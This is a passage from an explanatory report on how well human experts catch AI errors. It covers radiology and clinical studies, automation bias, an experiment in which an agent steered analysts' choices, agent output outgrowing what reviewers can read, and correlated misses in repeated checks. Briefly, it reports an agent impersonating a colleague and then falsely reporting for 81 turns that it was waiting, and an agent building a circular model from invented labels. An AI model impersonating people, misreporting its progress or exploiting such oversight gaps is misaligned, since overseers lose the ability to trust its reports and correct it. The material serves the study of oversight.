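The players Bilalić and colleagues studied sincerely believed they were still searching. A reviewer who has formed a first impression of a case may believe just as sincerely that they checked it thoroughly. When an AI system drafts the answer, the first plausible idea comes from the system, and a knowledgeable reviewer may recognize it faster than a novice would because it resembles many good past answers. This last point is only a guess, since the study did not test machine-made suggestions.

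### Radiologists and the gorilla

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts notice something they are not looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small lumps that can be early cancers. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible because attention is on another task.

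The radiologists found 55% of the nodules they were asked to look for, compared with 12% for 25 people without medical training. Four of the 24 radiologists saw the gorilla and none of the untrained people did, so the radiologists may have been slightly better at that too, although the difference is barely more than chance would produce.

Finding gorillas is not part of a radiologist's job, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) used a real medical problem in *The invisible breast cancer*. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a breast tumor about nine centimeters across. Two-thirds of them missed the tumor, and neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who missed it. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed it.

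The second group had no more expertise than the first, but they had a broader question to answer, and that made more difference than years of practice did. This supports the human-factors view that performance depends on how the work is arranged. It also shows how a good engineer who is checking only whether an AI agent's code meets the specification could miss a late-stage threat. If the code also sends customer data to the wrong place, the engineer may read that line without flagging it.

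#### Reading faster

Radiologists can interpret many chest X-rays correctly at a glance, but they make far fewer errors when they have time to look. In *Interpreting chest radiographs without visual search*, Kundel and Nodine (1975) showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too briefly to move their eyes around the image. The radiologists were right about 70% of the time, compared with 97% when they could look freely. They therefore missed or misjudged about three images in ten after a glance, but only three in a hundred with unrestricted viewing.

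Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) tested a more realistic change of pace in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*. Five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and then at about twice that speed. They missed major findings in 10% of cases at normal speed and 26.6% at the faster speed.

That is worse than the drift-diffusion model would suggest. If a person with a 10% error rate halves the time spent on a decision and nothing else changes, the model predicts an error rate of about 19%. One possible reason for the gap is that radiologists spend part of their time on each scan opening it and dictating the report. If they could not shorten those parts, they must have cut the time spent looking by more than half. But with only five readers, the difference could also be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that qualified people miss more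 when they hurry than of how much more they miss.

### When a machine has answered first

The people in the chess and radiology studies so far had to form their own opinion, whereas a reviewer of an automated decision starts with the system's. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), the experiment with 27 radiologists described earlier, compared results by experience. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them and made some of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, every group classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right about 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%.

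Experience therefore more than doubled the radiologists' chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points. That group had only five members. The study also predates the AI systems hospitals use now, and a radiologist who has worked with a good system for years may treat it differently from one who first uses it in an experiment.

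Skilled reviewers can lose the most from automated help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers. The group is small, but the result makes sense. A reader who would have found a faint tumor unaided doesn't benefit from having it marked, and may look less closely when the software marks nothing.

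#### Doctors and drafted messages

Many American doctors now answer patients through online portals, and AI systems can draft the replies. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check those drafts in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty practicing primary care doctors handled a simulated inbox in which four drafts contained errors. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct it, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

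These doctors were competent to notice the errors, but sending an unedited draft suggests that many never considered its content. Neither training nor a stricter legal duty of competence would do much to fix that. Doctors may read more carefully in their own practice, but they also have less time there.

Doctors may still be useful for noticing what a draft leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI models that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. When facts had been added or altered, the models scored the faulty note below the correct one 79% to 94% of the time. When facts were missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 planted-error study, also led by Biro, in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors,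 though not necessarily often. A doctor knows what a note on chest pain should contain, and so has something specific to look for.

#### Teachers and harsh grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates the effect of a machine's advice from the effect of any advice. The researchers showed education experts the same piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient. The score was labelled as a person's for some experts and as an AI system's for others. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from one researcher's university.

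The researchers measured how far each teacher's corrected score remained from an objective rating. When the original score was too harsh, that distance was 22% larger under the AI label. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. Over half of the effect for harsh scores seemed to come from teachers seeing a strict AI system as more able and more responsible.

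So the teachers placed extra trust in a machine when it was severe, but not in machines generally. This is worrying for systems whose worst mistakes are accusations, such as Robodebt's demands for money that people did not owe. All the teachers had been trained to grade, but this did not prevent the effect. Monash Business School reports that the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were the younger ones, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. These groups probably overlap, and differences between subgroups are often less reliable than an experiment's main result. Still, an employer might well have chosen these teachers to oversee an AI system.

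The experiment varied the label and the direction of the error, but not the time available. Experts can therefore fail to correct a machine even without a deadline. A deadline could make this worse by leaving them less time to move away from the suggested score, though the study didn't test that.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized experiment, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice program had raised productivity,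 then recommended expanding or ending the program.

Four choices between two defensible options came up along the way, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. For each, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favor, and gave it hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. They also instructed it not to falsify data and to switch if the data clearly favored the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German site about AI.

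The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. Many analysts probably had no opinion beforehand, since KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when the agent agreed.

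This experiment measures deference, not missed errors. Neither option was wrong, so there was nothing to detect, and no detection rate or d′ to calculate. An analyst who accepts a reasonable suggestion on a close question may be using time sensibly. In normal use, an agent's preference might also reflect something it has learned about which method works better, whereas here a coin flip determined it. Deferring on a close call does not prove that the same person would accept a blunder.

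Using the agent may even have prevented serious errors. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses done without AI had severe flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The typical analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. If an organization banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence, their analyses might be more independent but also more often wrong.

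But deference matters a good deal to anyone who treats the expert's signature as a separate check. The four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for guessing the more common one, though Herdağdelen and colleagues did not plan that calculation in advance. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the influence seems to have come from the early choices. A reviewer who reads only the final recommendation would find a competent analysis with nothing obviously wrong.

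When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result from long before AI agents existed. Researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduates listings with manipulated prices, and the prices influenced the experienced professionals as much as the students. The students admitted that the listed price had affected them, while most of the professionals denied it and cited the property and the neighborhood instead.

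Analysts with more research experience, self-rated expertise or education did not reliably defer less to the agent, 凤凰网 reports. The study had 50 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from expertise. Nearly a third of the participants had no more than two years of professional experience as analysts, and all were new to farm advice. A specialist in agricultural economics might have had firmer opinions, but the analysts who had an opinion gave it up more often than not when the agent disagreed.

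### More output than anyone can read

The experts in these studies examined one case at a time, but people who supervise several AI agents have much more to review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

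*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the report's estimates of how long it would take to read a week of agent output in each department. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute.

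At that speed, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of it, and an expert who read twice as fast could read about 19%. In terms of Naito's inequality, V × L is more than ten times C, so no plausible amount of skill would let a reviewer read it all in that time.

Reviewers can skip much of what an agent writes, because it is intermediate work or routine logs that nobody needs, and experts may be good at choosing which parts to read. But for an engineer who reads 9% of the output to see half of the problems, the chosen pages must contain about ten times as many problems per page as the rest. The true share might be lower than 9%, because code takes longer to read than ordinary prose.

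The agents give reviewers little help in choosing which requests to handle first. One engineer quoted in the report compared them to people who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as someone else asks for help with a bleeding finger. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) notes that agents spent 80% of the time in their sessions waiting for a person's input, and an employee who reads carefully keeps them waiting longer. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". In the drift-diffusion model, that pressure lowers the boundary a for experts and novices alike.

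Anthropic's accountants already have 43 hours' worth of material to read each week. A typical accountant probably has far less, because Anthropic makes the agents and its staff use them more than almost anyone else. But agents are spreading to other firms.

### What experts notice when they look

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, come closest to testing expertise, an AI agent and a deadline together. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a hiring test that normally allowed applicants several days. The data did not record who had left, so the agent tended to invent that information from some of the columns and then predict it from the same columns. The resulting model looked about 90% accurate, but that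 figure did not measure how well it could predict whether anyone would leave.

Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 handed in one with this flaw. Two experts noticed the circular reasoning in their own models, but no novice did. The eight experts also averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for the twelve novices. With so few people, that gap could be due to chance.

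Some experts had the best understanding of anyone in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. One of these had handed the work to several agents at once, chosen not to look at their intermediate steps, and run out of time before reviewing the result. In the terms of the earlier table, this person had the expert's fast drift but used almost none of it. Three of the eight experts could not correctly answer whether the data recorded who had left, although the written instructions stated that it did not.

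Ma and colleagues asked people to rate their own expertise, so some of the experts may have overrated themselves. People who trusted the agent more at the outset did not produce better work either, according to graders, though they were more confident in it when they finished.

Expertise seems most valuable when people without the relevant knowledge would miss the problem. A security engineer told Anthropic (2025) that its Claude model had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like a proposal from a talented junior colleague. Only someone with experience would have recognized the danger. Anthropic also analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people with expertise in the subject succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors. People chose their own tasks, so the experts may have picked ones they could handle, but the result agrees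 with what Ma and colleagues saw among the experts who stayed involved.

These successes all depended on someone examining the work. Expertise did little for doctors who sent drafts unread or for radiologists who were searching for something else. Competence can protect a reviewer, but only one who also has time and a reason to look. Even experts cannot keep up with 424 hours of reading a week, but they can follow a single flawed model if they take the time to examine it.

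In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who took that time finished less. The seven who best understood what they had built completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the other eleven. Some of the seven may have understood more because they did more of the work themselves, which was slow. A manager who judged the 20 people by how much they finished in half an hour would have rewarded those least able to say what was wrong with what they had built.

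## Do many earlier chances to notice a problem add up?

Many chances to notice a problem can give less protection than expected, because the looks may not be independent. Organizations often count on repeated chances because a reviewer who has no time to examine a piece of work today may see it again next week, and a colleague may see it the week after. If each look caught a problem half the time and the looks were independent, two looks would miss a quarter of all problems and ten would miss about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). In practice, doctors have repeatedly passed X-rays as normal while a tumor was visible on them, in some cases for years.

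### When some problems are hard on every look

Repeated looks at a problem are rarely independent. A problem missed once is more likely to be missed again, because some problems are harder to see than others. Two developers might both refuse a command that openly deletes a database, but both approve one that deletes it through a script with a harmless name.

Suppose that each problem has its own chance p of being caught, which stays the same on every look, and that p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems. A single look still catches half of them on average. A given problem escapes ten looks with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of p. If every problem had a p of 0.5, only about one in a thousand would escape. More than nine in ten of the problems that escape were hard to see from the start, with a p below 0.2.

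The beta distribution extends this to other patterns. It has two parameters, a and b, and the average chance of catching a problem is a / (a + b). The larger a and b are, the more alike the problems are. The chance that n looks all miss is

M(n) = [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + n − 1) / (a + b + n − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that one more look fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. If a and b are both 1, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the product of the first n is 1 / (n + 1). The correlation between any two looks at the same problem is 1 / (a + b + 1).

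In every row of the table, the average look catches half of all problems.

| How much problems differ | a and b | Correlation between looks | Missed by two looks | Missed by ten looks | Share of the remainder that an eleventh look catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Very large | 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Somewhat | 5 | 0.09 | 27% | 1.1% | 25% |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 33% | 9.1% | 8% |
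| Mostly very easy or very hard | 0.5 | 0.50 | 38% | 17.6% | 5% |

In a trial with two reviewers, a correlation of 0.09 raises the share of missed problems only from 25% to 27%, so it would be easy to overlook. Over ten looks, the same correlation raises the share elevenfold.

The last column matters for a threat that reaches the final check before harm. When p varies evenly, the first look catches half of the problems, the second catches a third of those that remain, and the tenth catches one in 11. The tenth reviewer may be as skilled and fresh as the first, but earlier reviewers have already caught most of the easy problems. An organization that tested this reviewer on problems that had not been through earlier checks would measure a detection rate of 50% and badly overestimate what the last check adds.

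Looks can also be linked because one affects the next. Suppose that all problems are equally hard, but every miss makes people less careful, so that the chance of a catch starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one miss, 1/4 after two, and so on. Ten looks will again miss one problem in 11. A count of misses therefore can't distinguish hard problems from reviewers who influence one another. A new reviewer who knows nothing about the earlier looks would help if reviewers were influencing one another, but not if the problems were hard.

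### Cancers visible on earlier images

Screening programs keep their old images, so doctors who find a cancer can check whether it was visible earlier. The Mayo Lung Project, a study from the 1970s, gave male smokers a chest X-ray every four months. *Impossible errors* (Maskell, 2018) describes a later analysis of 50 cancers from the outer part of the lung, 90% of which were visible on at least one earlier X-ray.

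Better scanners have not removed the problem. *Retrospective review of lung cancers diagnosed in annual rounds of CT screening* (2014) covers 104 patients whose cancer was found at a repeat scan. On the previous scan, 23% of the cancers were not visible, 54% were visible but missed, and 23% had been noted as abnormalities but not classified as malignant. All 80 visible cancers were at the earliest stage then, and 14 had progressed beyond it by diagnosis. However, Health Imaging reports that 17 of the 56 missed cancers were smaller than three millimeters, too small for doctors to have followed up even if they had seen them.

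In Norway's breast screening program, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. For *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, Hovda, Tsuruda and colleagues (2020) asked panels of five radiologists to review the previous mammograms of 1,225 women, taken two years before screening found their cancer. The panels judged that 22% of the cancers had been obvious on the earlier mammogram, 32% had shown minor or nonspecific signs, and 46% had shown no signs.

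The 22% is the share of cancers found two years later that were classified as missed, not the share of visible cancers that radiologists miss, because the study left out cancers caught the first time. Suppose radiologists catch 900 of 1,000 visible cancers. If the next round finds the 100 they missed and 350 that were invisible before, a panel looking back will classify 100 of the 450, or 22%, as missed, even though the radiologists caught 90% of the visible cancers the first time. These studies show that trained people can pass over visible cancers and that having two readers doesn't always prevent it, but they don't show how often it happens.

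### Does hindsight make old problems look obvious?

Maskell, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, thinks many of the Mayo cancers were "impossible errors". In one of his examples, a scan shows a tumor in a woman's colon. The radiologist then finds a scan made two years earlier to look for kidney stones, and can see something like a polyp in the same place. Maskell argues that nobody could have called it a polyp at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe they would have predicted it.

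Knowing the answer can change what radiologists see as well as what they think they would have seen. Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms for three seconds each and asked whether the abnormality was a mass or a calcification. Each image appeared at five levels of visual noise, sometimes clearest first and sometimes noisiest first. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.60 on the noisiest versions if they had already seen the clear version, and 0.55 if they had not. The effect is small, but someone who reviews an old image usually knows much more than these radiologists did, including where the tumor is.

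A fairer test is to give the old images to radiologists who don't know what happened next. Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous mammograms in patients with impalpable breast-carcinoma*, did this with the earlier mammograms of 73 women whose cancers were too small to feel. These radiologists saw evidence of cancer in 41% of the women. Readers who had the later mammogram for comparison saw it in another 34%. By this measure, a little under half of the cancers visible in the earlier mammograms were seen only with hindsight.

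*In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* (2022) points to a similar effect. Reviewers judged that 19% of a set of earlier mammograms showed clearly visible tumors that the original readers had missed, but the figure fell to 12% when they judged from the images alone. Even 12% may be too high, because readers are more alert when a batch is full of difficult cases.

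Readers who don't know the outcome can also find more cancers just by flagging more images, so it matters how many healthy images they flag. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists reread exams without knowing the outcome and scored their suspicion from 1 to 5. At least two of the five gave a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher to 43% of the exams of women whose cancer appeared at the next screening round, and to 48% of the exams of women who stayed free of cancer. The rereadings therefore did not separate the two groups at that threshold. Once the five knew the outcomes, they agreed that 19% of the cancers had been missed.

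The original readers' own scores suggest that hindsight doesn't fully explain that result. In *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (2023), Hovda, Larsen and colleagues looked up the scores that the two Norwegian radiologists had recorded at the time. Among cancers that screening later found, at least one radiologist had given a suspicious score to 31% of those a panel classified as missed and 10% of those with nothing visible in retrospect. The radiologists gave these scores before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot have affected them.

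Some of the missed cancers were therefore detectable, and in nearly a third of them a radiologist had flagged something. The program discusses any exam that either reader finds suspicious, so it must have cleared these women during that discussion or after further tests. In the other 69%, neither reader flagged anything. A second reader cannot help much with cancers like those. A different rule for settling disagreements might help with the first group, but it would also cause more false alarms.

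People who investigate failures of automated systems face the same difficulty. After a database is deleted, the command responsible stands out in the log, and the developer who approved it looks careless. An investigator could mix that command with a hundred harmless ones and ask other developers, who don't know the outcome, which ones they would refuse to approve.

### How one look affects the next

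Misses can cluster because some problems are hard, but also because a first impression can change how people interpret what they see later, as in the Einstellung effect among chess players. The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes an experiment in which ten radiologists read the same mammograms with different patient histories. A reassuring history made them less likely to order further tests for women who had cancer. When the researchers attached false histories to five cases, an average of four of the ten radiologists changed a diagnosis they had already made from the same images.

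A note that a case "passed all earlier checks" is usually accurate, and it gives the reviewer good reason to expect less trouble. But if every reviewer reads the note before looking at the case, an error at the first check can influence all the later ones.

Seeing poor evidence first can make something harder to recognize. Schill and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people watched blurred pictures of common objects slowly come into focus. Those who started with the blurriest pictures had more trouble recognizing the objects, probably because they guessed wrong early on and were slow to give up the guess. A reviewer who follows a problem from its first faint signs could therefore have more trouble recognizing it than someone who first sees it later.

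#### Continuing with a plan

Airline crews sometimes continue with a plan after changing conditions have made it unsafe. Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos call this plan continuation bias in *The Limits of Expertise* (2007), a study of 19 airline accidents in the United States. In June 1999 the crew of American Airlines Flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, as a thunderstorm moved over the airport. The controller gave them several reports of shifting winds and falling visibility, and each was a chance to break off the landing. They continued, and eleven people died when the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

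Conditions often worsen in small steps during a landing approach, so no single report may seem like enough reason to stop, even if the flight crew would have refused to start the approach in the final conditions. The crew also gets busier as it nears the ground, which leaves less time to reconsider. Hindsight can mislead too, because other crews have continued in similar weather and landed safely, and someone who studies only accidents won't see the warnings those crews received.

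AI agents can fail in much the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

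These agents had many chances to notice the mistake, but the chances were far from independent because each step started from the beliefs left by earlier steps. The percentages have the same limitation as the cancer reviews, since all 95 runs had failed and the study therefore excluded any run in which an agent noticed an error and recovered. A supervisor who reads only such a team's progress reports would be misled too, because the reports repeat the mistake.

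#### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for when readers stop searching too early because they have already found something. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a reader who finds an abnormality in one breast and overlooks a cancer in the other. *Pitfalls in diagnosis of infiltrative lung disease by CT* shows a scan of a patient with a known lung disease. The radiology report did not mention a small spot at the edge of the diseased area. Five months later the spot had grown, and it proved to be cancer.

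These are teaching cases, so they illustrate the mistake but don't measure how common it is. If it is common, different reviewers would tend to miss the same problems. For example, an engineer who finds an untidy function in an AI agent's code may send it back, check the correction and approve the change without reaching the line that leaks customer data. A second engineer would probably notice the same untidy function first and could miss the leak in the same way.

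Relying on earlier looks can also be useful. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports on healthy women whose mammograms an AI system had rated as high risk. When radiologists could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, they scored 93% of the exams as negative. For a separate group of women with no earlier images, they scored only 58% as negative. Something that has looked the same for years is usually harmless, and knowing this spares many women unnecessary tests. The same reasoning could lead a radiologist to dismiss a slow-growing cancer. Judging each mammogram independently could reduce that risk, but more healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

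### Relying on the other checker

A second reviewer can also change how carefully the first one works. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people use automated aids, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced all but six of these events. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

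Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. The aid made people much worse at catching its failures, so the person and the aid were far from independent. But the aid improved performance overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility also tended to miss more, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

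Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the aid. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number, and the published version of the study, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), concludes that teams and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error. If two people each missed about 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event less than 10% of the time, or about 0.6 of the six.

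This counts against the view that a second reviewer reliably adds protection, but the copilot here had only a limited reviewing role. The copilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through and could not press the buttons, so the copilot had to tell the pilot about any problem in time for the pilot to act. Two students in a laboratory may also watch each other's work less closely than two airline pilots, who train to do this.

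Some of the effect may be *social loafing*, in which people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone, although one attentive member should have kept a group's errors at about the level of one person even if the other two contributed nothing.

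The same concern applies to the requirement in Article 14 of the EU's rules that two people separately confirm a biometric match. If the second person knows that the first has already confirmed it, or that someone else will check afterwards, the two confirmations may be little more reliable than one. Keeping the checks separate therefore matters at least as much as having two people do them.

### Two checks on 1,053 dangerous commands

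In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, human testers and an automated check judged the same commands, which makes it possible to measure how much their misses overlap. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 937 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and that the testers blocked six that the check had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
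|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands. If their catches had been independent of the machine's, they would also have blocked 13.6% of the 116 commands that the machine allowed, or about 16, but they blocked six. Putting a person behind the automated check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with the 90.5% expected under independence.

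If the cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. But Anthropic's article does not say how many different commands the cases involved. If most of the 116 misses came from a few commands that the check always allowed, they are much weaker evidence of a general overlap than 116 independent misses would be.

The testers did not see the automated check's verdicts, so reliance on the check cannot explain the overlap. More likely, some commands were hard for both to recognize as dangerous. The correlation between the two sets of results is only about 0.09, the same as in the second row of the earlier table, but it was enough to eliminate more than half of the extra catches expected if the results were independent.

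But the overlap matters less than how few commands of any kind the testers blocked. Even if their decisions had been fully independent of the machine's, they would have let 100 of the 116 commands through. A reviewer who independently caught 80% of dangerous commands would have stopped about 93 of the 116 and raised the combined rate to nearly 98%.

The result in real use could be better or worse than six in 116. A developer who knows the project might recognize a dangerous command that both a paid tester and the automated check would miss. But the developer would also know that the check had already allowed the command, and Skitka's students missed far more when they had a machine to rely on.

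## Can review be rearranged so that more problems are caught?

An organization that gains little from adding a human reviewer after an automated check can redesign the reviewer's job by shortening review sessions, changing what the reviewer sees and when, or leaving some decisions entirely to a machine. These changes address different causes, so one that reduces tiredness may not help a reviewer who trusts the machine too much.

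### Breaks, rotation and workload limits

Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break, but if someone has to keep watching, a break requires a second reviewer. Suppose a fresh reviewer catches 85% of problems and a tired one 75%. Two people who take turns would catch 85%. If both watched the whole time, each would tire to 75%, but together they would catch 94% if their misses were independent, and about 88% if their misses had a correlation of 0.33. Either way, they would catch more than by taking turns. But if relying on each other lowered each person's rate to 65%, the pair would catch only about 80% at the same correlation, and taking turns would be better.

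Rotation loses less working time because reviewers do other useful work while they are away. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" and bringing in outside experts, who have not grown used to the system. This advice is plausible, but it is not a test result. A new team also knows less about what is normal, and the Allegheny call workers seem to have done well partly because they knew their cases.

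A legal limit on workload protects the time reviewers have for each item. In the United States, cytology screeners, who examine slides of cells for signs of cancer, may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. They must take at least eight hours to examine 100 slides, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each, and the limit falls in proportion for shorter shifts. The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it every six months.

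Such a rule caps V, the number of items in Naito's inequality, for each reviewer. An employer whose caseload doubles then has to hire someone or accept a backlog, instead of quietly halving the time per case. The rule can't make screeners use the time well, and it doesn't change how rare cancer is. It would also be hard to apply to AI agents. Anthropic's engineers would each need more than ten full-time readers to get through a week of agent output, so capping how much each person reads would in practice cap how much the agents produce.

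### Handing the task back

In the flight-simulator experiments on complacency, people missed many failures of an automated system that monitored the engines. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a test of giving that job back to people for a while. People flew three half-hour sessions, and every group caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring the automation poorly did so, and the control groups kept the automation throughout. When the automation came back on, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures.

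It isn't clear why this worked. Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people what a malfunction looks like, or corrected an inflated opinion of the machine. It also exposed them to every malfunction, including those the machine would have handled, so problems stopped being rare for a while. The change of activity alone may have been enough, in which case a simpler interruption would work as well.

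The manual period took up a ninth of the 90 minutes. Little output is lost when a person can do the machine's job at about the machine's speed. A developer who wrote code by hand for a ninth of the week would lose far more, although doing one or two complete tasks by hand might bring some of the same benefit. Returning the task only to people who are monitoring badly saves effort, but the employer first has to identify them.

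### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. For example, reviewers of an automated system can record their own judgment before they see the system's.

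*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of showing people an AI's suggestions, in an online experiment with 199 participants. For each picture of a meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

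On the meals that the AI got wrong, people working without it picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw its suggestion immediately did so 8% of the time, and people in the three forcing groups did so 27% of the time. Forcing therefore reversed a little less than half of the drop in accuracy that the bad advice caused. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than having to wait.

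Across all meals, people did about equally well with forcing (57%) and without it (56%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%, though the true loss could be smaller. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. If only 1% were wrong and the effects stayed the same, forcing would cause about 26 new mistakes for every error it prevented. A hospital might accept that if the prevented errors would have been deadly and the new mistakes only led to another test.

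People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit varied between people. When a correct answer had to include both the ingredient and its replacement, forcing raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among everyone else, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

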